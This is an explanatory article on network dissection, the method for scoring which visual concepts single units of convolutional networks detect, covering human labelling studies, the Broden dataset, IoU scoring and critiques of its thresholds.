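# Network dissection: measuring which visual concepts single units of a convolutional network detect

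## Convolutional networks, their units and what it means to interpret one

Network dissection is a method for finding out which visual concepts, if any, the single units of a convolutional neural network respond to. Bau, Zhou and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published it in *Network Dissection* (2017). The method runs a trained network on a large set of images labelled for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. It then names each unit after the concept whose labelled regions best match the places where the unit is active. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its units match. The group used this score to investigate why some networks are easier to interpret, unit by unit, than others.

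Researchers had by then found several units whose meaning seemed obvious. One unit in a network that classified photographs of places responded to table lamps, one in an object classifier responded to bicycle wheels, and one in a network that generated video responded to people. The lamp unit is curious because the place classifier was trained with labels that gave only the kind of place in each photograph.

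### From pixels to activation maps

A convolutional network passes an image through a sequence of layers, and each layer turns one stack of number grids into another. The image is the first stack. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of three grids, for red, green and blue, with 150,528 numbers in all.

A convolutional layer contains a set of filters. A filter is a small block of weights, which are numbers that training has adjusted. The layer lays the filter over one patch of its input, multiplies each weight by the number under it, and adds up the products together with a constant. If the sum is positive, the layer writes it into a new grid; if it is negative, the layer writes zero. Then the filter moves on by a step and the same thing happens again, until it has covered the whole input. For a filter *k* that moves one step at a time, the value at position *p* is

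$$a_k(p)=\max\Big(0,\;b_k+\sum_{j}\sum_{d}w_k(j,d)\,x_j(p+d)\Big)$$

Here *x<sub>j</sub>* is the *j*-th grid of the input, *d* runs over the offsets inside the filter's window (nine of them for a 3 by 3 filter), *w<sub>k</sub>* holds the weights and *b<sub>k</sub>* is the constant. The weights are the same at every position, so the new grid is a map of how strongly one pattern is present at each place in the image.

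In network dissection, a unit is one such filter together with its output grid. The grid it produces for one image is its activation map.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes AlexNet, whose fifth and last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 filters and therefore 256 units. Each unit produces 169 values per image, arranged in a 13 by 13 grid. The paper lists 43,264 "neurons" for this layer (256 × 13 × 13) because it counts a filter again at every position, whereas network dissection counts it once. Each conv5 filter covers 3 by 3 positions in only 192 of the fourth layer's 384 grids, because the designers split the network across two graphics processors. Every value in an activation map therefore comes from a weighted sum of 1,728 numbers.

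AlexNet also has pooling steps between some of its layers, which shrink the grids by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The grids measure 55 by 55 after the first convolutional layer and 6 by 6 after the pooling step that follows conv5. The last three layers are fully connected. They have no grid, and they output a probability for each class.

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the image that can influence its value at one position, and it grows with depth. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, give a simple example with stacked 3 by 3 filters. The first covers 3 by 3 pixels, the second draws on 5 by 5, and the third on 7 by 7. Pooling and larger steps make the field grow much faster. For a unit at the pooled output of conv5 (pool5), it is 195 by 195 pixels, which is most of the image.

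The region that actually influences a unit is much smaller. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured it in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* by covering up parts of images. For each unit, they took the images that activated it most strongly and made about 5,000 copies of each, hiding an 11-by-11-pixel patch in a different place in every copy. A large change in the unit's value meant that the hidden patch mattered. They mapped these changes for each image, centred the maps on the point of strongest response and averaged them. The table gives the region's size as the side of a square, in pixels, for the same architecture trained on two different datasets.

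| Layer | Largest possible field | Measured, training on Places | Measured, training on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

At pool5, the units' field sizes vary around these averages by some 20 pixels either way. A field of about 70 pixels spans roughly a third of the image's width, which is enough to contain a lamp or a head in many photographs but seldom a whole kitchen. The measurement used only the images that activated each unit most strongly, so it may not hold for weaker responses.

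### The networks and their training sets

Five architectures recur in this literature, all from the years 2012 to 2017. Transformers have since replaced convolutional networks in some uses.

AlexNet, which has five convolutional and three fully connected layers, is the oldest of these networks, and researchers ran most of the controlled experiments on it. A version of it won the 2012 ImageNet competition, missing the correct class in its five best guesses for 15.3% of test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. VGG-16, by Simonyan and Zisserman, has 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. It uses 3 by 3 filters throughout, and its convolutional layers widen from 64 units to 512. *Going Deeper with Convolutions (2014)* introduced GoogLeNet, which has 22 layers with weights and consists largely of modules that apply filters of several sizes to the same input in parallel. ResNet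 adds the input of each small group of layers back to the group's output, which made much deeper networks trainable. The version that Bau and colleagues tested has 152 layers. In DenseNet, every layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) added a 161-layer DenseNet to the comparison in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method.

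Each network learned from one of two collections of photographs, ImageNet or Places. The competition version of ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, and most show a single object, such as a dog or an ostrich. Places contains scenes such as kitchens, living rooms and coasts. Its subset Places205 has 2.4 million images in 205 classes, and its subset Places365 has 1.6 million in 365. In both collections, each image has a single label, which doesn't specify where anything is in the picture.

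Researchers can train the same architecture on either collection, changing only what the network has to classify. The 2014 paper by Zhou and colleagues does this with AlexNet's architecture, which reached 57.4% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 50.0% on the 205 scene classes. The scene task is particularly interesting for interpretation because a network could do well at it by detecting objects for which it never had labels. The bed, lamp and side table, for example, are largely what make a room a bedroom.

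### Units as axes

At each position of its grid, conv5 outputs 256 numbers, one from each unit. These numbers form a vector in a 256-dimensional space, and each unit is one axis of that space. The set of these axes is the unit basis.

Other axes could carry the same information. Suppose a layer has just two units, one that responds to lamps and one that responds to stairs, and their values at some position are 3 and 1. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the same point has coordinates (3 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.83 and (3 − 1)/√2 ≈ 1.41. A later layer could undo this rotation exactly before its own computation, so the network's answers need not change. But the first new coordinate rises with both lamps and stairs, while the second rises with lamps and falls with stairs, and neither axis has an obvious name. We therefore can't tell from a network's accuracy whether its units have meanings we can name.

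One mechanical reason to expect the unit axes to be special is that the network replaces negative sums with zero in each unit separately, so it treats these axes differently from all others. Whether that pushes training towards axes a person can name is an empirical question.

Early evidence suggested that single units are no more meaningful than random directions. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the two by looking at pictures. Write φ(*x*) for a layer's output on image *x*, and *e<sub>i</sub>* for the axis of unit *i*. From a set of images that the network had not trained on, they picked those with the largest value of ⟨φ(*x*), *e<sub>i</sub>*⟩, which is the unit's activation. They then replaced *e<sub>i</sub>* with a random direction *v*, which gives a random weighted mix of all the units. On handwritten digits, the top images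 for one unit shared a rounded lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. On AlexNet too, the top images looked meaningful for both units and random directions. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information lies in the space as a whole and that single units have no privileged place in it. If they were right, the lamp unit is something of an accident of which directions one chooses to examine.

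But their method shares a weakness with most of the striking pictures of units from those years. Over the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, one conv5 unit produces 8.45 million values. A row of ten top images shows only the peak of that distribution, not how many lamps failed to activate the unit or what else activated it almost as strongly. People are also good at finding a theme in ten pictures. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found that the top images for one random mix of conv5 units looked like those of a consistent head detector, while a score over the whole dataset showed a poorer match.

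Some units have no single theme. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization (2016)*, which generated images to activate chosen units as strongly as possible, reports that units in AlexNet's first two fully connected layers tend to respond to a variety of concepts. One image blended a yellow dog with a bathtub. Researchers now call this response to multiple concepts polysemanticity, and it is one of the main reasons to study directions instead of single units. As *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens (2022)* explains, a network may spread each feature over many units, and may even represent more features than the layer has units. If so, even a well-executed unit-by-unit search will miss much of what the layer has learned.

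### What the 2017 authors set out to measure

Bau and colleagues asked whether a single unit stands for something a person can name, and how to tell without relying on a few good pictures. They used the idea of a disentangled representation, whose variables correspond to meaningful factors of the problem. A scene classifier would be disentangled in this respect if it had one unit for beds and another for lamps, and entangled if every unit responded a little to both. At the extreme, each variable matches exactly one concept, but Bau and colleagues did not expect to find this in a trained network, since earlier work had shown that a concept often corresponds to a combination of units.

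They nonetheless chose to measure single units against single concepts. The longer paper by Zhou and colleagues defines the interpretability of a representation as its "degree of alignment with human-interpretable concepts". Measuring this alignment requires images labelled with a broad range of concepts (the Broden dataset), a record of how each unit responds to those images, and a score for how much the unit's active regions overlap with the labelled ones.

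This definition is narrower than the word "interpretability" may suggest. It does not measure accuracy, so two representations can be equally useful for classification and have very different scores. It does not count concepts that a group of units represents jointly. A unit also scores badly if it matches a sensible concept that the dataset has no label for. A label describes only what a unit responds to, so knowing that a unit matches "lamp" does not explain how the earlier layers produced that response, what the later layers do with it, or how the network classifies a scene as "bedroom". On the project page for the method, Bau, Zhou and colleagues call the observations so far "just a hint" that such networks may not be completely opaque.

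The definition provides a quantity for comparing networks. With it, the MIT group could ask whether interpretable units reflect a special alignment of the axes or are, in their word, a "chimera", and which training conditions lead to more of them.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. In the oldest method, people look at the images that activate a unit most strongly and write down what the images have in common. Automatic scoring replaces their judgement with a measured overlap, and human raters can then check the resulting labels. Rotating a layer's axes tests the claim of Szegedy and colleagues quantitatively. Researchers have also compared trained networks with different designs, different training data, or training tasks that need no human labels. Because such networks often differ in several ways, it also helps to retrain one network with a single change or to follow the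 same units during training.

All of these studies relate a unit's activity to what is in the image, but a unit could match trees very well without the network using it. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, therefore forced chosen units of a VGG-16 to output zero and measured which scene classes the network could no longer recognise. More recent methods describe units in free text instead of using a fixed list of concepts, so labels can express more but are harder to verify.

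## People label the units of a scene classifier

The table-lamp unit and the receptive-field measurements above come from *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, which Zhou, Khosla, Lapedriza, Oliva and Torralba released in December 2014 and presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2015. They wanted to know what a network learns internally when it is trained only to name the kind of place in a photograph. It might learn textures, the overall layout of a picture, fragments that mean nothing to a person, or whole objects.

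Scenes suited this question better than objects did. People divide a face into eyes, nose and mouth because those parts have functions and names, but a network could divide it differently and recognise it just as well. The parts of a face always sit in much the same arrangement, so many divisions would work, and we can't say in advance which one to look for. The parts of a scene are objects, whose positions vary freely from one picture to the next, and the same objects turn up in different kinds of scene. If units for whole objects appeared in a scene classifier, there would be little doubt about what kind of representation it had learned.

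Zhou and colleagues compared two networks with AlexNet's architecture, one trained on ImageNet (the object network) and one on Places205 (the scene network). The networks' internal representations clearly differed. A linear classifier using the object network's features reached 40.8% accuracy on the scene test, against 50.0% for the scene network. To find where the networks diverged, the group ran about 200,000 photographs through both, roughly half of objects and half of scenes, and picked the 100 images with the highest average activation in each layer of each network. At pool2, 55% of these images showed objects in the object network and 47% in the scene network. At the second fully connected layer, the shares were 78% and 24%. The large differences began at conv4.

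### Deleting parts of an image

In the first experiment, Zhou and colleagues removed as much of an image as possible without changing the scene network's classification. They divided each correctly classified image into segments, then repeatedly deleted the segment whose removal lowered the correct class's score the least, until the network misclassified the image. The last version it classified correctly contains roughly the minimum information the network needs to recognize the scene.

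They first divided the images automatically into edges and regions. In bedrooms, the bed's region usually remained, and in art galleries, the paintings on the walls did. This suggested that certain objects were crucial, so they repeated the procedure on images from the SUN database, in which people had outlined and named every object. These labels let them count how often each object remained.

| Scene | Objects left in the reduced image (share of images) |
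|---|---|
| Bedroom | bed 87%, wall 28%, window 21% |
| Art gallery | paintings 81%, pictures 58% |
| Amusement park | carousel 75%, ride 64%, roller coaster 50% |
| Bookstore | bookcase 96%, books 96%, shelves 96% |

The network's answer evidently depends on what lies inside the outline of the bed, but we can't conclude from this that any single unit represents beds. The texture of the bedding might be enough, and hundreds of units might contribute to the answer. The result also depends on the order of deletion, since the procedure always removes the region that lowers the classifier's score least and never restores it. A bed was not always necessary, since the reduced image contained none in 13% of the bedrooms.

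### Asking people what a unit responds to

Zhou and colleagues measured receptive fields so that they could show people the right part of each image and find out what single units do. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most and used the measured regions, about 72 pixels across at pool5, to cut each image down to the places where the unit was strongly active.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then looked at the 60 cut-down images for each unit. They wrote down the common theme, such as "car", "blue" or "vertical lines", and marked the images that didn't fit it. They also assigned the theme to one of six levels: simple element, colour, material or texture, shape, object, or scene. To catch careless answers, the group added three images with strongly negative scores, and workers could submit only after marking these as misfits.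 According to the longer paper by Zhou and colleagues, three workers described each unit independently and stated how confident they were. When the group later needed a single label for a unit, it used the most common description, or the most confident one if the workers disagreed.

The share of the 60 images that fit the theme is the unit's precision:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{60-\text{number of misfits}}{60}$$

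A unit counted as a detector if its precision was above 75%, which means at least 46 fitting images out of 60. In a talk on the study, Zhou and colleagues showed the following pool5 units:

| Unit | Workers' label | Type | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | legs | object part | 96% |
| 76 | ocean | scene | 93% |
| 13 | lamps | object | 84% |
| 112 | pool table | object | 70% |
| 22 | dinner table | scene | 60% |

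The two table units fall below the cut-off. Their labels show how much the choice of level depended on the workers, who called a pool table an object and a dinner table a scene.

Human labelling had an advantage at the time because no dataset had labels for everything from edges to scenes. A unit might respond to the top two-thirds of a face, which has no ordinary name and no annotation, and a person would still see at once what the images had in common. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016) later found the same advantage in networks trained on objects. People identified nearly all the object parts that an automatic detection test found in the filters, as well as others, including several that the annotated dataset did not contain.

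### Which objects appeared

In both networks, most units in the early layers responded to simple elements, colours and textures, while units that responded to objects and scenes became more common at conv4 and pool5. Torralba said in MIT News' *Object recognition for free* (2015) that more than half of the first layer's units responded to simple lines or colours. The scene network had a larger share of high-level units than the object network at both conv4 and pool5.

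At pool5, Zhou's *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports 151 object detectors among the scene network's 256 units and 59 among the object network's 256. The paper reports that 115 of the scene network's units did not detect objects, which would leave 141 that did, and neither source explains the discrepancy. On either count, the scene network had more than twice as many object detectors as the object network, even though it had never received an object label.

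Several units often detected the same object. The scene network had nine units for people and six for lamps. Different lamp units responded most to different types of lamp, and different people units to people at different sizes or doing different things. In the object network, 23 units responded to dogs or parts of dogs. This is less surprising, since ImageNet has many animal classes and the network's object units tended to match the classes it was trained to recognize.

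The object network's lower count, 59 against 141, may partly reflect how well our vocabulary fits the two tasks, rather than how orderly the networks are. The group had argued from the start that the useful parts of an object may have no names. A unit that responds to an unnamed part of a dog's head could be as consistent as a lamp unit and still not count as an object detector.

The same difficulty affects the 115 units in the scene network. Zhou and colleagues suggested that training may have been incomplete, or that these units represent scenes by texture or parts. Torralba told MIT News that the units might detect objects poorly, or detect pieces that nobody knows how to name, or that "we just don't know what they are doing".

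The group checked some labels beyond the top 60 images. Using the object outlines in SUN, they measured how well a unit's active region covered the labelled object and how the unit's precision changed as they lowered the threshold to find more examples. They reported very high performance for many units. This is stronger evidence than a row of top images, because the SUN annotations also include the lamps that a lamp unit missed. The method is close to the idea behind network dissection, although here people labelled the units before the group measured them.

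### Why these objects and not others

A scene photograph contains many objects, but the network developed units for only some of them. It may have learned the objects that appear most often in its training images, or the ones that help it tell one kind of scene from another.

To compare these explanations, Zhou and colleagues used 8,220 fully annotated SUN images that were not in Places but came from the same 205 scene categories. They matched the workers' labels to SUN's object names by hand and counted the pool5 units for each object. They compared these counts with how often each object appears in SUN, where a few objects are very common and most are rare. They also measured how well each object alone identifies scenes, and compared the unit counts with the number of scene categories for which each object was the most informative.

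The number of units per object correlated 0.54 with the object's frequency and 0.84 with its usefulness. Squaring these correlations shows that frequency on its own accounts for about 29% of the variation in the number of units, and usefulness on its own for about 71%.

The second correlation matters because frequency and usefulness can come apart. By Bayes' rule, seeing an object *o* changes the probability of a scene *s* by the factor

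$$\frac{P(s\mid o)}{P(s)}=\frac{P(o\mid s)}{P(o)}$$

If walls appear in 90% of bedrooms and 90% of all images, the factor is 1, and seeing a wall doesn't change the probability that the image shows a bedroom. If beds also appear in 90% of bedrooms but in only 2% of all images, the factor is 45. With 205 equally common categories, seeing a bed would raise the probability of "bedroom" from about 0.5% to 22%.

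Training changes a filter only if the change reduces errors in the scene label. A unit that detects beds would reduce them, but in this example a unit that detects walls would not. The number of units that detect an object correlates more closely with how useful the object is for classifying scenes than with how often it appears. We would expect this if object detectors emerge because objects distinguish scenes, and the opposite if exposure alone were the cause.

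I would not treat the comparison as proof, though, and the reasons are fairly ordinary ones.

Frequency and usefulness overlap, because an object must appear in a scene's photographs to help identify the scene, and the paper gives no correlation that holds either one constant. The measure of usefulness counts only the best object for each category, so an object that came second fifty times and never first would score zero. Variety of appearance could also matter. People look very different from one picture to the next, and if each unit covers one appearance, the network would need many units to detect people for that reason alone. The correlation comes from one trained network. According to MIT News, the group was already retraining from scratch in 2015 to see whether the same objects would emerge again.

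Two later studies fit the usefulness explanation. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* examined networks trained on objects and found that parts that help to distinguish object classes emerge much more than other parts. On average, only 7% of the filters corresponded to named parts of a given object class, and about nine filters were largely responsible for recognising the class. The pattern that Zhou and colleagues found for objects within scenes seems to hold for parts within objects too.

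Zhou and colleagues had ended their paper by asking which other tasks would lead units to detect other objects. The second study, *Learning Sight from Sound* (Owens, Wu and colleagues, 2017), used a different task. The researchers grouped the soundtracks of 360,000 videos by their statistics and trained a variant of AlexNet to predict the group from a single frame. They then looked at the 60 images, out of 200,000, that activated each conv5 unit most strongly, and called a unit object-selective if at least 60% of them contained the same object. They found units for objects that often make characteristic sounds, as one would expect if the task determines which objects units detect. But the training images also differed, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the images. The same is true of the comparison between ImageNet and Places.

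### Limits of human labelling

Sixty images out of 200,000 are only 0.03% of the set, so precision, like any row of top images, reflects only a unit's strongest responses. A unit can score well and still miss most examples of its object. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in an ImageNet-trained AlexNet that had 98% precision for monarch butterflies, although its top 60 images included only 59 of the 1,241 butterfly pictures. For the scene network, the check against SUN's outlines partly addresses this problem, but only for objects that SUN's annotators had named.

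A vaguer label can also give the same unit a higher precision, because a worker who writes "furniture" will mark fewer misfits than one who writes "armchair". The pool-table unit would count as a detector at the 60% threshold that Owens and colleagues used, but it does not at 75%. Counts of detectors are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same images, instructions and threshold.

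The amount of labelling was the more immediate obstacle. The paper reports labels for pool1, pool2, conv4 and pool5, which together have 992 units. At 60 images per unit, labelling every unit once means viewing 59,520 images, and having three workers label each unit raises that to almost 180,000. VGG-16 has 4,224 convolutional units, and ResNet has more than a hundred layers. Retraining a network changes its units, so each retrained version would need to be labelled again. In his slides, Zhou calls manual annotation "not scalable" for this reason, and the group replaced the workers' judgement with an automatic comparison against images that people had labelled once, in advance.

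## The Broden dataset and the overlap score

Automatic scoring needs images in which people have already marked where each concept appears. For example, if annotators have outlined every lamp in a large set of photographs, a program can find where a unit is active and measure how much of that area lies on lamps.

No single dataset had labels for everything from colours to scenes, so Bau and colleagues merged several into the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, or Broden.

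### What Broden contains

Broden draws on five earlier datasets. ADE20K has photographs of scenes, each labelled with a scene name and outlines of the objects and their parts. Pascal-Context and Pascal-Part have photographs from the Pascal collection, with objects labelled in the first and parts, such as an animal's legs, in the second. OpenSurfaces has outlines of materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset has pictures of textures such as "chequered". A program assigned the colour labels, giving every pixel one of eleven common colour names based on earlier research into how people name colours.

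Bau and colleagues report a total of 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts in their conference slides. The table shows how the labels divide into categories, with Bau and colleagues' example for each.

| Category | Labels | Source | Average images per label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE20K | 38 | street |
| Object | 584 | ADE20K, Pascal-Context | 491 | flower |
| Part | 234 | ADE20K, Pascal-Part | 854 | headboard |
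| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | metal |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures | 140 | swirly |
| Colour | 11 | generated by program | 59,250 | pink |

The number of images per label varies widely. A colour label appears on average in 94% of the images, while a scene label appears on average in only 38 images. Bau and colleagues kept only labels with at least ten images, so the score for one of the rarest concepts may depend on just ten.

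Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. In a picture labelled "street", every pixel counts as street, including the sky. A unit that responds only to the road surface will therefore overlap with just part of the labelled area, however consistently it responds to streets.

The source datasets often use different words for the same thing, so Bau and colleagues merged labels that shared a synonym, making each class correspond to an English word. They ignored distinctions of position such as "left" and "top". They also excluded 29 overly general synonyms, such as "machine" for "car", which might have merged cars with unrelated things.

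One pixel can have several labels after the merger. If Pascal-Part marks a black pixel as "left front cat leg", Broden labels it "cat", "leg" and "black". A unit active at that pixel gains some overlap with all three concepts, and only its behaviour on other images can show which fits best. If it also responds to the legs of dogs and horses, "leg" will score higher than the other two.

The rows of the table add up to 1,376 labels, 179 more than the stated total. Neither of the two papers on the method explains the difference, but it is probably due to labels that belong to more than one category. The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released allows such labels, and it takes ADE20K's names for objects and parts from one shared list. A word such as "door" could name an object in a room and a part of a car, and would then appear in two rows but count only once in the total. The code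 adds a suffix to scene and colour names that keeps them separate, so any duplicates should be among the other four categories.

### From activations to a label

Network dissection scores each unit as if it were a program for segmentation, the task of marking which pixels of an image belong to a given class. The score measures how well the unit's active region marks those pixels, though the unit was not trained for this task.

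The first step is to run every Broden image *x* through the network and record the activation map *A<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) of each unit *k*. This takes only forward passes, with no further training. Each unit in AlexNet's conv5 has a 13 by 13 activation map, so it produces about 10.7 million values over the dataset.

Next, each unit gets its own activation threshold *T<sub>k</sub>*, which it exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in all images:

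$$P(a_k>T_k)=0.005$$

For a conv5 unit, that leaves about 53,500 values, or slightly less than one grid position per image on average. Some images will have many active positions, and most will probably have none. Because the threshold is set by a share of each unit's values rather than fixed for all units, units with generally large values have no advantage over units with small ones.

The activation map is much coarser than the outlines. AlexNet takes images of 227 by 227 pixels, so each conv5 value has to stand for a patch about 17 pixels wide. Bau and colleagues therefore enlarge the map to the size of the annotation by bilinear interpolation, which fills in each new value as a weighted average of the nearest grid values. They place the original values at the centres of the unit's receptive fields. The enlarged map is *S<sub>k</sub>*(*x*), and the pixels where it reaches the threshold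 form a mask:

$$M_k(x)=\{p : S_k(x,p)\ge T_k\}$$

This mask is the unit's active region. If *L<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) is the region labelled with concept *c*, the score of unit *k* for that concept is the intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The vertical bars count pixels. The score is 1 if the two regions coincide everywhere and 0 if they never touch.

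The IoU adds up the shared and combined areas over all images before dividing. In an invented example with three images and a lamp unit, the first image has a lamp covering 400 pixels, and the unit is active on 300 pixels, 200 of them on the lamp. The second has no lamp, but the unit is active on 100 pixels. The third has a lamp covering 500 pixels, but the unit is inactive throughout the image. The shared area is 200 pixels and the combined area is 500 + 100 + 500 = 1,100, so the IoU is 0.18. The first image alone would give 0.40, but every false alarm and missed lamp in the other images lowers the score.

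The sums for a concept include only images that have at least one label from the same category. The ADE20K photographs, for example, have no texture labels, so if they were included, a unit that responds to a striped sofa would be counted as wrong about "striped" only because the label is missing. Excluding them is fairer, but a texture score then depends on how the unit behaves on pictures of textures, which may differ from how it behaves on ordinary scenes.

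Each conv5 unit receives 1,197 scores in this way, one for each concept, and is labeled with the concept that scores highest. If the highest score exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a concept detector. A unit may pass this cut-off for several concepts, but it is labeled with only the top one. The number of unique detectors is the number of different concepts among the detectors' labels.

The two counts can differ widely. In an AlexNet trained on Places365, Bau and colleagues found 81 object detectors among the 256 conv5 units, but they matched only 40 different objects. For instance, units 144 and 200 both matched "mountain", with scores of 0.13 and 0.11, so together they add one to the number of unique detectors.

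The released code also contains another counting rule, whose totals are not interchangeable with those from the paper's rule. The code saves each unit's best match in every category, and a plotting script counts every match above 0.04. A unit that exceeds this threshold for both "horse" and "brown" would count as both an object detector and a colour detector, whereas the paper's rule would count only the better match.

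According to the instructions with the code, dissecting conv5 takes about 40 minutes. A later rewrite, CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, runs much faster but gives slightly different results because it enlarges the activation maps with a different function. A unit that scores just above 0.04 in one version could score just below it in the other.

### What a score of 0.04 means

A cut-off of 0.04 sounds very low for calling a unit a "detector". How closely a unit with this score is related to its concept depends on how common the concept is.

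As a made-up example, suppose a unit is active on 0.5% of all pixels and a concept covers 2% of them. If the unit's activity were unrelated to the concept, the two would overlap on 0.5% × 2% = 0.01% of the pixels. Their combined area would be 0.5% + 2% − 0.01% = 2.49%, so the IoU would be about 0.004, a tenth of the cut-off.

The best possible score is also well below 1. Even if every active pixel lay on the concept, the active region would cover only a quarter of it, so the IoU would be 0.5/2 = 0.25.

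To see what happens at the cut-off itself, let *a* be the active share of the pixels, *c* the concept's share and *I* the share that belongs to both. The definition of IoU then gives

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{I}{a+c-I}\quad\Rightarrow\quad I=\frac{\text{IoU}}{1+\text{IoU}}\,(a+c)$$

At an IoU of 0.04, *I* is 0.04/1.04 × 2.5%, or about 0.096% of the pixels. A unit can therefore count as a detector when only 19% of its active area overlaps the concept and that overlap covers only 5% of the concept's area.

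The same calculation for other concepts, again with a unit active on 0.5% of the pixels, gives quite different results:

| Concept's share of pixels | IoU by chance | Highest possible IoU | Active area on the concept at IoU 0.04 | Concept covered at IoU 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0008 | 0.20 | 5% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 0.0025 | 1.00 | 8% | 8% |
| 2% | 0.0040 | 0.25 | 19% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.0048 | 0.05 | 81% | 4% |

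A unit can pass the 0.04 threshold for a concept that covers 10% of the pixels only if most of the unit's active region overlaps the concept. If the concept covers 0.1%, the unit can pass with 95% of its active region elsewhere. No unit can reach 0.04 for a concept that covers more than 12.5%, since 0.5/12.5 = 0.04. These figures assume that the unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels in the images that count for the concept. This share can differ when only some images have labels from the right category.

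In this method, "detector" means that a unit's strongest activity falls on a concept far more often than chance would predict. A detector may still miss most examples of the concept, and the concept may usually be absent where the unit is active. Chance is also a weak standard, because a unit that responds to any bright patch would overlap with lamps and windows much more than a random region would, without distinguishing between them.

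On the other hand, overlap by area can make a useful unit look worse than it is. A unit that was active at the centre of every bed and nowhere else would cover only a little of each bed and get a modest IoU, but it would be an excellent indicator of whether a picture contained a bed. Coarse grids also cause errors at the edges, because a patch 17 pixels wide cannot follow the outline of a thin lamp stand. Finding out whether a unit can tell images with a concept from images without it requires a separate test of the unit as a classifier.

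Many of the examples that the MIT group shows are well above the cut-off. The lamp unit in their slides scores 0.12. If the concept covered 2% of the pixels, this score would mean that 54% of the unit's active area lay on the concept and that the unit covered 13% of the concept. The project page by Bau and colleagues shows units for houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes from three networks, with scores from 0.058 to 0.293. A DenseNet unit in the slides scores 0.327. These are selected examples, however, and a count of detectors gives a unit at 0.041 the same weight as one at 0.3.

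### The choice of thresholds

The method's designers chose two values that determine which units count as detectors. The activation threshold of 0.5% sets the size of a unit's active region, and the cut-off of 0.04 sets how much overlap the unit needs.

Zhou and colleagues varied the activation threshold for the conv5 units of an AlexNet trained on Places205, so that between 0.25% and 4% of positions counted as active. At the strictest setting, fewer units matched objects because the small active regions missed some objects. At looser settings, more units were labelled with colours, textures and large regions. For example, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses at the usual threshold, but at a looser one the best match for both was "brown".

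Zhou and colleagues conclude that a tight threshold reveals the specific things a unit responds to. Both units seem to prefer brown things in general, and they differ only in what activates them most strongly. A label from network dissection therefore describes a unit's strongest activations. It covers far more of the unit's range than a row of ten or sixty images does, but it reveals little about what weaker activity means.

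Part of the shift towards colours follows from how IoU is calculated. If brown covers 10% of the pixels and horses cover 0.5%, a unit active on 0.5% of the pixels can reach an IoU of at most 0.05 for brown and 1 for horses. A unit active on 4% can reach at most 0.4 for brown and 0.125 for horses. The looser threshold therefore raises the highest possible IoU for common concepts and lowers it for rare ones, whatever the unit responds to. The 0.5% threshold favours concepts that cover about 0.5% of the pixels. It works against colours, which cover an average of one eleventh of the pixels each because every pixel is given one of eleven colour names. The mixture of colours and objects in a layer's labels thus depends partly on the threshold.

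The cut-off of 0.04 has attracted more criticism. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls it "surprisingly low" and objects that Bau and colleagues do not explain it. He adds that even the best units they show reach an IoU of only about 30%, which he considers weak evidence that single units represent human concepts.

Bau and colleagues reported in 2017 that changing the cut-off changes how many units count as detectors in every network, but not the networks' ranking by number of detectors. If one network has more detectors than another at 0.04, it should also have more at a stricter value. This supports using the count to compare networks, which was its main purpose.

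A stable ranking does not answer Freiesleben's objection about individual units, because every network's detectors could still be poor. The 2017 paper does not show that labels become trustworthy at a score of 0.04. The arithmetic above suggests that no single threshold could work for all concepts, because the same score implies very different error rates for rare and common ones. Human ratings of the labels are a more direct test.

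His point about the 30% maximum is less convincing. He takes it to mean that the regions match "only to 30%", as if a perfect unit would score 100%. But the activation threshold fixes the size of the active region in advance, so a unit could score 100% only if its concept covered the same share of the pixels. If a concept covers 2% of the pixels, a unit would have an IoU of only 0.25 even if every active pixel lay within the concept. We would need to know how much of the images each concept covers to say how far the best units fall short.

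### Biases that the group acknowledges

Zhou and colleagues list five ways the method may misjudge a network. The most basic is that Broden's list of concepts has gaps. Their example of a missing concept is "the corner of a room", which is easy to see but awkward to name. A unit that responded perfectly to such corners might even be labeled with another concept that overlaps with them.

A unit can also be too specific for the available labels. If it responds only to the legs of wooden stools, the nearest label may be "chair". Most of the area labelled "chair" will count as missed, and the unit may score below 0.04 even though its active region always falls within a chair. The IoU does not distinguish this unit from one that responds to chairs in general but often misses them.

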